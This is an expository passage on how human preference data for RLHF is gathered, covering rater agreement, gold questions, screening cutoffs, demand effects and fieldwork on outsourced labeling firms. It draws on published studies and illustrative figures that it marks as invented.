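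In the same comparisons, the largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One explanation is that individual quirks partly cancel out when a model learns from tens of thousands of labels, leaving its choices closer to the researchers'. With so few comparisons, the difference could also be luck.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) confuses the two rates, comparing them as if both measured agreement among annotators, and gives OpenAI's as 76 percent.

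### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broke the overall judgment into parts. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, based on published research about harmful language and a legal expert's advice. Raters completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks. In one task they chose the best of several replies. In another they saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had.

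One rule forbade the chatbot Sparrow from claiming preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. If Sparrow had said that the voting age should be 16, a rater would have had good reason to mark a violation, even if she liked the reply and thought the rule was silly. Glaese and colleagues trained separate reward models on rule-violation labels and preference labels, so their data distinguish a rater's judgment under a rule from her choice of the best reply. InstructGPT's rankings combined the two judgments. Even in Sparrow's data, the separation may be incomplete, because a rater who has spent an hour applying rules may keep applying them when she picks the best reply.

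Glaese and colleagues also tested whether narrow questions improved agreement. Two raters independently judged each of 1,078 conversations against the specific harm rules and against one general rule prohibiting harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for the general rule, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But in at least 19 conversations, raters using the general rule also flagged harms that no specific rule covered, so the narrower questions missed part of what raters considered harmful.

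*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports a similar gain from separating helpfulness and safety. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53 percent of safety comparisons, but only 61.65 percent when they gave one overall preference. Separating the questions also raised their agreement with the researchers. To give an overall preference, each rater must decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people differ on that. When the questions are separate, the researchers set the balance later, during training. Agreement probably rises partly because the researchers make this contested value judgment instead of the raters.

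### Gold questions without a correct answer

When a gold question asks for a preference, the requester has to choose the answer and treat it as correct. Anthropic's researchers considered the usual method of training labelers to match a small set of "golden" labels, but couldn't easily apply it to open-ended conversations. Instead they tried having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two replies on those topics. Removing workers with low scores would have excluded some of those who attempted the hardest conversations.

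Many companies have experts check a sample of each rater's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, call this the industry's main method of quality control but argue that it works poorly for preference labels, because two careful raters can legitimately disagree. Companies also can't easily judge a rater by how the finished chatbot performs, because it is trained on many people's labels.

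A related paper asks which questions can serve as gold questions despite this. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a simple model of a rater who pays attention to a fraction θ of the items and clicks at random on the rest. Let p be the probability that an attentive rater picks the answer that the requester has fixed. Then

P(rater gives the gold answer) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

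For a pair with p = 0.95, a fully attentive rater gives the gold answer 95 percent of the time and a random clicker 50 percent. Over 20 such pairs they average 19 and 10 matches, so the requester can easily tell them apart. Over 20 pairs with p = 0.60, the averages are 12 and 10. Each of these scores typically varies by about 2 by chance, so the requester learns little about who was paying attention.

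Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary items, so that raters can't recognize them. They selected such questions with a reward model and tested them on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The questions revealed raters' behavior better than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey items that tell respondents which option to click.

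But high certainty among raters can come from the guidelines. In the voting-age example, seven of ten raters liked the frank answer, but nine of ten thought the guidelines favored the reticent one. A requester who estimates p from trained raters would get 0.9 for the reticent answer and might adopt the pair as a gold question. Raters who then report their own views would fail it 70 percent of the time, however closely they read both answers. A requester who picks gold questions using a reward model trained on rule-following labels could end up choosing the same pair.

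The model used by Liu, Cai and colleagues assumes that attentive raters all choose the gold answer with the same probability, so any shortfall is due to inattention. An attentive rater who consistently holds a minority view would therefore appear careless. Estimates of noise in preference data have the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite work that puts the noise above 20 percent in many datasets, but without an independent right answer, the figure depends on whose choice counts as correct.

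Requesters can tie raters' pay to their performance on gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a scheme that gives raters base pay, plus a bonus if their answers suggest enough effort. Because raters adjust their effort to the test, adding gold questions only slowly closes the gap between what the requester gets and what it would get if it could see effort directly. When the number of gold questions n is large, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 14. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that pay rising steadily with measured quality does better, with a gap proportional to 1/n, so the same increase cuts it by a factor of 100. Both results concern effort. If the gold answers come from the guidelines, the bonus pays raters for following the guidelines carefully.

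Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters for self-consistency, which doesn't require a correct answer. A requester could, for instance, show a rater the same pair twice to see if she chooses the same answer. A rater with a minority view can pass this check, but one who always applies the guidelines can too, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It may also penalize honest people on close calls, since the PRISM data showed raters giving the same exchange quite different scores.

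### How a cutoff changes the mix of opinions

Laboratories often set a cutoff on screening tests and gold questions, which can change the mix of opinions among the raters who remain. Suppose 100 careful people apply to label data. On contested pairs like the voting-age one, 60 lean toward frank answers and 40 toward reticent ones. The frank group still chooses the reticent answer 20 percent of the time, and the reticent group chooses it 80 percent of the time. The researchers always favor reticence.

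The screening test has 20 pairs. On 15 of them one answer is clearly better, and every careful applicant matches the researchers 90 percent of the time. The other five are contested. Applicants pass if they match the researchers on at least 15 pairs, the 75 percent that OpenAI used as a soft cutoff. The table shows how many applicants pass this test and how many would pass if all 20 pairs had a clearly better answer.

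| Applicants | Pass with 5 contested pairs | Pass with only clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who lean frank | 51%, or about 31 people | 99%, or about 59 people |
| 40 who lean reticent | 97%, or about 39 people | 99%, or about 40 people |
| Someone clicking at random | 2% | 2% |

The applicants favor frankness 60 to 40, but those who pass the mixed test favor reticence 39 to 31. On a new contested pair, the reticent answer gets 44 percent of labels from all applicants and 53 percent from those hired. In Bradley-Terry terms, a score gap of 0.24 in favor of the frank answer becomes 0.14 in favor of the reticent one. A reward model trained on the hired group's labels would therefore rank the reticent answer above the frank one, although no applicant has changed her mind or read any guidelines. The contested pairs also do not help catch careless applicants, since someone clicking at random passes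 either test 2 percent of the time.

These figures are invented, and the effect depends on how many contested pairs the test contains. If one pair in 20 were contested, 97 percent of the frank group and 99 percent of the reticent group would pass, and the mix of the two groups would hardly change. OpenAI's flagging test deliberately included sensitive and political material, so contested items were probably not rare.

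Stricter selection strengthens the effect. Some researchers select the raters with the highest agreement, whom *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls "super raters". In this example, about 21 applicants who lean reticent and one who leans frank match the researchers on at least 18 of the 20 pairs. Repeating the test matters too. If the laboratory gives the hired group a fresh test of the same kind during the project, about 16 of the frank group and 38 of the reticent group remain.

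Real raters can also adapt. A rater who prefers frank answers and wants to keep the job may notice which choices pass the checks and start making them. The dataset then no longer records her preference for frank answers, even though she is still in the pool.

### What laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories' more recent procedures are harder to trace. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. His example of rater instructions is still the set that OpenAI released for InstructGPT. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preference data. NVIDIA did disclose some of its methods for HelpSteer3-Preference, including a rule that drops outlying ratings. This rule can act like a screening cutoff, except that it removes individual labels instead of people.

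Lambert also describes how laboratories buy preference data from outside vendors. The buyer and the vendor first agree on long instruction documents that cover corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of these early batches because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes the data will improve its model. Meta collected preference data for its 2023 model Llama 2 in 14 such stages.

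Discarding early batches makes sense if raters were still learning the task. But a buyer may also judge a batch poor because the raters interpreted the guidelines differently from its own staff. In that case, the discarded labels are the best evidence of how raters judged before anyone corrected them.

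## Guessing what the requester wants

When the guidelines don't cover a case, a rater can use her own view or try to work out what the requester would say. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for documenting how datasets get their labels, workers tend to try to work out the requester's view. They assume the requester knows better because the requester supplied the data and the list of possible labels, so they judge from that standpoint, although they often know little about what the labels are for. The finished labels rarely show which approach a rater took, as with the control group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

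### From a cue to a changed answer

Psychologists have studied this kind of guessing since the early 1960s, mostly among participants in experiments. Martin Orne argued in 1962 that participants try to be "good subjects". They look to the recruitment notice, the materials and the researcher's manner for signs of what the researcher expects, and then behave accordingly. The resulting change in their answers is called a demand effect. The signs can be as slight as a researcher's smile or the title of a study, according to Simply Psychology's reference article *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*.

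For a demand effect to occur, a participant has to notice a cue, guess what the researcher wants, and adjust her answer to fit the guess. She may miss the cue or guess wrong. She may also guess correctly and not care, or do the opposite out of contrariness. Social desirability bias is a separate problem, in which people give the answer that makes them look good, whatever the researcher hopes to find.

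de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, express these steps in a simple model. To a first approximation,

answer given = own answer + r × b

A rater's own answer is the one she would give if she had no wish to please anyone. The term b is her belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certainly a lower answer) through 0 (no idea) to +1 (certainly a higher one), and r is how far she would move her answer if she were certain. Suppose a rater scoring replies from 0 to 100 would give one of them 40 on her own, her r is 20, and she half suspects the company likes replies of this kind, so b is 0.5. She then gives the reply 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50.

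In the model, r grows with a rater's wish to please and shrinks the more she minds departing from her own answer. A rater who barely cares which of two replies is better therefore has a large r, because she hardly minds switching. Cues should matter most on close calls, which the inconsistent PRISM ratings suggest are common in chatbot data.

### What a rejected task costs

Crowdworkers also have a financial reason to please the requester. On Mechanical Turk, requesters pay only for work they approve (Silberman and Irani, 2016, *Operating an Employer Reputation System*).

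In *Taking a HIT* (a HIT is Amazon's name for a single task), McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) examined how rejection affects workers. They asked US workers to comment on the parts of Mechanical Turk's participation agreement that affected them most. The 391 people who replied left 1,092 comments, 437 of them about rejection. That share overstates how much rejection concerns workers, since two of the eight discussion topics were about rejected work. But the comments make clear how rejection harms workers. A worker whose task is rejected loses the pay for time she has already spent, and the requester may keep the work. Her approval rate also falls, which can shut her out of better-paid tasks. The requester doesn't have to answer if she asks why.

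Workers accepted some rejections as fair, for example when someone hadn't read the directions. McInnis and colleagues identified seven sources of risk behind rejections that workers considered unfair, including unclear evaluation criteria. Workers protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar requesters and choosing tasks with concrete criteria. Some of the people who most dislike guessing what requesters want may therefore never take a subjective labeling task.

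Rejections can keep an annotator from getting later work. de Quidt and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rate above 95 percent and more than 500 completed tasks, which they describe as fairly standard for research on the site. If a worker had 485 of her first 500 tasks approved, or 97 percent, and a requester then rejected a batch of 50 items she had labeled, her rate would drop to 88 percent. She would need 751 approvals in a row to get back above 95 percent. A wrong guess about what the requester wanted can therefore cost her far more than the pay for the batch.

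How often this happens is less clear. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 percent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid. Yet *Boomerang* (2019), a paper on reputation systems for crowdwork, reports that workers' acceptance rates are often above 97 percent regardless of the quality of their work. Both figures can be right, because a worker who faces a 3 percent chance of rejection on every task has a 94 percent chance of at least one rejection after 92 tasks. Nearly everyone has had the experience, but most submitted work still gets paid. A rater who gives her sincere opinion may run little risk, though she may not know that when she answers.

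### Experiments that told people what researchers wanted

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested whether telling people what a researcher hopes to find changes their answers, as it should if they are keen to please. The study repeated five published political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 people. Three surveys ran on Mechanical Turk, where Mummolo and Peterson thought demand effects were especially likely because workers need to protect their approval rates. The other two ran through the survey company Qualtrics.

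In one experiment, people chose which of two news items they would rather read, each from a named outlet such as Fox News or MSNBC. Some first read that the researchers expected people to favor outlets friendly to their own party, others read that the researchers expected the opposite, and a third group read nothing about the purpose. Across the studies, about a third of respondents who weren't told the hypothesis could later pick it from a list. In the first two surveys, stating the expectation raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points, but it did not make people's answers more favorable to the stated hypothesis.

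Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this sometimes worked. In one experiment, people were less willing to attack a country building nuclear weapons if it was a democracy, and the bonus increased that difference by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on attitudes to welfare recipients, the increase was 5 points and only borderline significant. On Qualtrics, the bonus had no detectable effect. Respondents there were much less likely than those on Mechanical Turk to identify the hypothesis after being told it, which suggests that many weren't reading closely.

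de Quidt and colleagues found small effects from mild cues and much larger ones from direct requests. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, some 16,000 of them on Mechanical Turk, and covered 11 standard tasks from economics. In one, people decided how much money to give a stranger, and in another they pressed keys for ten minutes. A weak cue told participants that the researchers expected people to do more, or less, than they normally would. A strong cue said "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less.

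| Cue | Average gap between people pushed up and people pushed down | Range across the 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ("we expect") | 0.13 standard deviations | near 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong ("do us a favor") | about 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations puts the average person pushed up above 55 percent of those pushed down, and a gap of 0.6 puts that person above 73 percent. The strong cue didn't change anyone's pay. In the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the researcher as much as a 20 percent increase in performance pay.

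Gaps of this size could change a preference dataset. Suppose that 70 percent of raters choose the frank answer to a question about the voting age after a hint that the company likes frankness, and that raters' leanings on the question follow a bell curve. If the hint had instead been that the company likes reticence, about 65 percent would choose the frank answer given the average weak effect, and 47 percent given the average strong effect. In the second case, a majority vote would select the reticent answer. Hiring more raters wouldn't correct this, because they would all receive the same hint.

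Later studies mostly agree that telling participants what researchers expect has small effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) covers 2,254 people on Prolific, some of whom learned the hypothesis before they divided money, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Knowing the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study, but there was no evidence that it changed their behavior, judgments or attitudes. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports attempts to distort four well-known results by pushing the groups being compared in opposite directions. These attempts didn't eliminate or reverse any of the real differences, but they sometimes produced a false one in larger online samples. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026)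 reviews the field and concludes that their potential impact is limited.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers stated the hypothesis or otherwise made their expectation explicit. On average, this moved answers 0.21 standard deviations toward the expectation, but the effect varied widely. The likely range for a new study ran from 0.46 standard deviations away from the expectation to 0.89 toward it, so someone planning a labeling project can't assume the effect will be close to the average.

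### Whether survey results carry over to paid labeling

Most differences between surveys and labeling projects suggest that raters will respond more to cues about what the requester wants than survey respondents do. One difference is attention. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, raises the possibility that demand effects look small in surveys only because respondents are so inattentive. Laboratories screen raters for care and keep checking them, so raters are more likely to notice a cue.

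A rater also has more chances than a survey respondent to learn what the requester wants. Mummolo and Peterson point out that survey respondents usually see one version of an experiment and have to work out what the others were before they can guess its purpose. A rater sees hundreds of pairs with both answers side by side, and gold questions may show her which choices the requester marks wrong. Online surveys also remove contact with the researcher, which is the main source of cues in laboratory experiments, but labeling projects often restore it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, talked with their select workers every day on Slack. In an outsourcing firm, a manager may pass on his own guess about the client's wishes.

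A survey respondent who gives the answer she thinks the researchers want knows that she is misreporting her opinion, but a rater who chooses the reticent answer because the company probably wants it may consider this the correct way to do her job. She would then have no reason to resist the cue, and her r in the formula would be large.

Mummolo and Peterson's main measure would also miss some changes that matter for labels. They tested whether knowing the hypothesis widened the gap between two groups that had read different versions of a question. If it had raised everyone's support for war by 10 points, the gap would have stayed the same and they would have recorded no demand effect. A reward model learns from the answers themselves, so it would learn the full increase. de Quidt and colleagues measured changes in the answers, so their figures are a better guide to labeling.

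The strongest reason for doubt is that the Mechanical Turk workers in these surveys had approval rates to protect and still didn't respond to information alone. They may have seen no risk, since a researcher who asks for an opinion has little excuse to reject one. The 25-cent bonus is closer to paid labeling because money depended on the answer, and it changed some results on Mechanical Turk. But participants knew exactly which answers would earn it, while a rater usually has to guess both what the requester wants and whether a wrong guess will have consequences. Demand effects in labeling are probably larger than the weak-cue figures suggest, but none of these studies can show by how much.

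### Beliefs about the model in training

Raters may also guess how the system will behave after training on their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road. If she expects it to drive badly, she should prefer the long one, even if the clips she compares both show safe trips, because training will encourage the car to take the road she chose.

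Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry form but changes the score. A clip's score is the sum, over its steps, of

(value of the action taken) − (value of what the car would usually do)

Both values depend on how the rater expects the car to drive afterward, so two raters who both want a fast, safe trip can choose different clips because they expect the car to drive differently. Earlier models based on regret calculate both values for a perfect driver.

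Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on people, using clips from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned participants to three groups: one first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one was faster and the other more cautious. The instructions said the answers would be used to improve a self-driving car.

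Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence. The group that saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues class as small. This means that a random person from the crash group has a more cautious average than a random person from the good-driving group about 66 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show which video had the effect.

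Participants wrote less favorable comments about the car's safety after the crash video, which supports the view that their beliefs about the car changed. But the video could also have been a demand cue. Someone who sees a crash at the start of a study may conclude that the researchers care about safety and choose the cautious clip for that reason. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

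A rater who relies on a belief about the car is still applying her own values to what she thinks will happen, so the belief isn't strictly a perceived task norm. But it makes her labels harder to interpret. If she picks the cautious clip, she may value caution, or she may like speed and distrust this car.

Raters' mistaken beliefs can also lead to worse training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters judging an agent that moved around a grid with cliffs, and varied how often the agent's moves were random. When no moves were random, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a rater who believed half were random. When half were random, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who believed none were. But when 10 percent were random, labels from the rater who believed none were led to a better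 score than the accurate rater's, 3.11 against 1.47.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of how the current model behaves before asking for their preferences. They warn that a company could use these examples to steer the labels, for instance by hiding the model's failures, and advise drawing them from a representative sample of the model's behavior.

There is little direct evidence about people who rate chatbot answers. The demand experiments used survey questions and economic games, and Dandekar and colleagues used driving clips, where most people already know what a crash looks like. A comparable test for chatbots might show some raters a model inventing a legal citation, show others the same model answering correctly, and then ask both groups to choose between a confident answer and a hedged one. If the first group chose the hedged answer more often, we still wouldn't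 know whether they distrusted the model or thought the company wanted caution.

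## How clients' interpretations reach raters in outsourced labeling

Participants in the demand-effect experiments read messages that the researchers had written for them. Many raters learn what the client wants less directly. They work for an outsourcing firm that sells labels to the client, and several layers of staff pass the client's wishes down, fill in what the client left out and correct labels that don't fit. A few researchers have studied this at first hand, but their fieldwork covers mostly the labeling of photographs and video, so it is only indirect evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

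### From a product plan to a label

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on several weeks of fieldwork at two labeling firms in the summer of 2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly young and from very poor neighborhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were all refugees or migrants from the Middle East and were usually paid by the picture. The study also draws on 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labels.

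In one Sofia project, a Spanish client wanted photographs of damaged cars labeled. The labeling firm's founder, whom the researchers call Eva, believed the client was building an app to assess damage for insurers. The client sent a PDF of step-by-step instructions and a labeling program made for the task. Raters chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and then classified its type and severity.

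Eva explained the instructions to the team in English. Ali, who labeled pictures and also ran the project, translated them into Arabic and watched the raters practice. The raters then worked from home and sent him questions on Slack. If their outlines were poor or their labels inconsistent, he called them back to the office. Eva described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

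The purpose of the labels didn't reach the raters. Ali didn't know why the client wanted the pictures labeled and hadn't asked, since the instructions usually contained all he needed. A rater who knew that an insurer would use the labels might judge a dent by what it costs to repair. A rater who didn't know had only the client's examples and Ali's opinion to go on.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a later study, describes a longer chain in Buenos Aires. (A *dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power works.) An area manager receives the client's document and hands it to a project manager, who assembles a team and, with the team leader, briefs it. Raters label the data, reviewers confirm or correct the labels, and quality analysts measure the results and report to the client.

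Elisabeth, a reviewer at the Buenos Aires firm, told Miceli and colleagues that she takes questions she can't answer to the team leader, who asks the quality analysts, who ask their contact at the client. The client has the final say. Sometimes the interpretation starts with the client's own customers. Dean, an engineer at the Berlin company, told Miceli and Posada that his team translates a customer's business requirement into the labels it needs. He defined noise in the data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

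Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, found much the same arrangement in India, where they interviewed 25 raters, most of whom labeled images for self-driving cars. They also interviewed ten managers and other industry experts in several countries, and 12 people who used labeled data. Each file usually went through three checks. A checker responsible for four or five raters examined every label, a senior checker reviewed a sample, and the project manager made a last check before delivery. Mistakes went back to the rater, who corrected them the next morning, and the corrections did not count toward her daily target.

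Checks like these can produce labels that match the client's interpretation whatever the raters think. Suppose raters label 1,000 contested items and depart from the client's interpretation on 300. The checker catches 80 percent of these departures, which leaves 60. The senior checker looks at a fifth of the files and catches 80 percent of the departures there, or about 10, which leaves about 50. The delivered labels then match the client's interpretation 95 percent of the time, although the raters' own answers matched it only 70 percent. These figures are invented, but firms in the Indian study typically reached about 98 percent accuracy before delivery, and some raters said their companies wanted no errors at all.

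Records of who entered each label wouldn't recover the raters' views, because raters enter the checker's corrections themselves. Corrections take time that doesn't count toward a rater's target, so she does better to learn how the checker judges responses and label that way from the start.

### A project with no categories from the client

In one project at the Buenos Aires firm, the client, a large local company, left the interpretation to the raters. It wanted to count and classify the vehicles entering a gas station from camera footage. It gave several labeling firms the same trial task and planned to sign a contract with the best. It didn't supply a list of vehicle types, so the team had to invent logical categories that didn't overlap.

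Three raters, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first video together, which was an hour long. They began by counting everything, and some of them soon lost track. The team leader suggested agreeing on categories first, so that each rater could count one kind of vehicle. They settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. During the count, raters proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the quality analyst approved them. The group then faced harder questions about whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances and police cars need their own categories.

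The team couldn't answer these questions from the video, because the answers depended on what the counts were for. A company planning its fuel deliveries might want trucks counted separately from cars and not care about SUVs, while one studying its customers might care a lot about SUVs. The team didn't know which kind of company it was working for, which worried several members. Nati, the quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". Miceli and colleagues concluded that the team was asking what the client would want instead of what the footage contained.

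Miceli and Posada describe what appears to be the same project and add that the client wanted the category names in "neutral Spanish", without local idioms. Raters and managers had many discussions, trying to guess which names for vehicles the client would consider neutral.

A team might adopt a client's interpretation for several reasons, not all of which involve submission. On an earlier project, Elisabeth had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she decided that she "had been wrong all along". Nati's firm was competing for a contract, and she hoped that a client who liked its figures would buy more hours of work. Most people also care little about the categories themselves, such as whether an SUV is a car, so they give up almost nothing by adopting the client's view. Under the model of demand effects that de Quidt and colleagues proposed, raters should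 shift this kind of judgment most readily.

The evidence is also more limited than Nati's remark suggests. It comes from one project with a team of six, and the person who described the guessing was a quality analyst, whose job is to satisfy clients. The three raters may have thought mostly about vehicles and left it to her to consider what the client wanted.

Still, the project bears on preference data, because a requester who wants raters' own judgment might expect to get it by leaving out the rules, roughly as Anthropic did when it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The gas station team was given no rules but looked for them anyway, and it formed a perceived task norm with almost no cue about what the norm was. Nobody had told the team that the client had no preference, or that the firm wouldn't suffer if they guessed wrong.

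### Do raters come to find the client's labels obvious?

Miceli and colleagues argue that raters not only obey the client but come to see its categories as self-evident, so that they no longer notice anyone has imposed them. They take the idea from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "symbolic power" for the authority to impose meanings that then seem part of the natural order. In their account, raters see the labels as correct and find it natural that the client and the managers know best what the labels should be.

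Their main example is another Sofia project, in which raters classified faces for a phone's facial recognition software. The client emailed instructions to mark each face as male or female and assign it to an age group, with boundaries at 16 and 65. The email also listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The researchers thought these judgments were far from straightforward and repeatedly asked how raters made them. The question surprised Ali, who pointed to the email, zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" Nobody on the team had asked him anything about the project.

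Ali's answer could mean that he thought sorting people into seven ethnicities was a sensible way to describe them, or only that he found it easy to see which box the client would want ticked. He answered a question about age by showing the researcher the instructions, which fits the second reading somewhat better. Raters who call the work easy could also agree with the client. Most people would label most of those faces "male" or "female" without any client's influence, and Miceli and colleagues report that the client's labels mostly coincided with what raters saw.

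The fieldwork can't show that the client's categories changed how raters saw the faces, because it doesn't establish how they would have sorted the faces before reading the email. Elisabeth's case comes closest, since she held a firm view before the client overruled her, but she might have revised only her idea of what the client had asked for.

The conditions of the interviews in Sofia also made dissent hard to detect. The company proposed the interviewees, most spoke limited English, and a colleague translated for some of them. A refugee paid per image has little to gain from telling a visitor that the client's categories make no sense. The researchers also state that they chose firms that hire from vulnerable groups partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent there.

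Later fieldwork reached raters in other ways and found more doubt among them.

| Where and when | How the researchers reached raters | Language | How raters described the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia, 2019 | The firm proposed them | English, often limited | Clear and easy |
| Buenos Aires, 2019 | Through the firm | Spanish | Mostly clear, unless the client gave no categories |
| Venezuela, 2020–21 | Through workers' groups on Facebook and Discord | Spanish | Often confusing, sometimes wrong |
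| India, 2020–21 | Through a recruitment agency | English | Some saw them as the client's preference |
| India, 2022 | Observation at work, with the firm's permission | English and local languages | Often ambiguous |

The Venezuelan interviews come from Miceli and Posada, who studied 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews. Their study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because the Buenos Aires firm is evidently the same, several interviewees have the same code names, and one of Eva's remarks appears in both papers. But the Venezuelan interviewees were new, and they worked on three online platforms, which the researchers approached without the companies' help.

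Some of these raters had a task much like the one in Sofia, sorting faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Many Latin American interviewees said these categories, which came from a US company, made no sense to them. Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, said the requester gave many examples but real posts were rarely so simple. He thought the requester wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would. He expected the requester to mark his work wrong if he followed his own reading.

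Gonzalo knew that his view differed from the requester's. Miceli and Posada conclude that instructions often don't seem self-evident to raters, who follow them anyway. They attribute this compliance largely to poverty and dependence. Platforms could ban a rater without explanation, and one interviewee relied on her platform earnings to buy insulin.

Raters in Buenos Aires gave a different reason for deferring. Most said that when unsure they would follow the requester, because it knew what system it was building and how it planned to sell it. This seems a good reason if a label's purpose is to make a product work, since the company making the product usually knows best which distinctions matter. A rater who defers for this reason understands that the categories are the client's and not part of the natural order.

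The evidence that raters defer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they stop noticing what they defer to. All four studies found deference, among salaried staff and freelancers on three continents. Raters found the labels obvious mainly where the tasks were simple or the interviews went through the employer. Whether raters notice their deference matters to anyone hoping to learn their values by asking them. Gonzalo could have explained where his own view departed from his labels, but a rater who had fully absorbed the client's categories could not, even though their labels would look the same.

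### How disagreement disappears along the way

In principle, the route that carries questions up to the client could also carry objections, but it seldom does. One of the Indian raters told Wang and colleagues about a client that wanted the grass beside roads labeled. The client rejected the finished work because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines hadn't asked for. The rater objected that the two could be almost impossible to tell apart in some images, and that the distinction sometimes made no difference, because a self-driving car keeps 30 centimeters away from any object and would never reach grass behind a fence. His superiors attributed the objection to laziness.

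Only one of the 25 raters reported that a client had adopted a suggestion, which was for a magnifying-glass icon in the labeling program. Another rater used the "no class" label for objects that fitted no category. She said that using it didn't mean the label was right, and that the criteria were the client's, "up to their liking". The clients knew little about who the raters were or how they worked.

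Scoring gives raters another reason to keep quiet. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed 160 hours of work at two Indian labeling centers in the summer of 2022. Whenever a checker changed a label, the firm recorded the original as the rater's error, with no way to record it as a disagreement. Errors lowered the rater's accuracy rate, which fed into a performance score from 1 to 4. The score also had a "goodwill" component, which included how compliant she had been.

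Raters adapted by avoiding contested items. A rater named Teju had to decide whether two products in an online shop were the same, but couldn't tell if one was a film or a video game. Several colleagues read the descriptions and weren't sure either. One advised her to skip the task, because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. When raters skip a hard case, it gets no label from them, and the dataset doesn't show that four or five people looked at it and couldn't agree.

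At other times the colleagues did reach an answer together. Raters often turned their screens toward a neighbor to ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. In one case, three or four raters followed a family through a store without checkouts, some of them tracking one child each, to work out what the family had taken. The firm's records attributed each of these decisions to one person. Statistics such as kappa assume that raters judged separately, so agreement among raters who had conferred would look like stronger evidence than it is.

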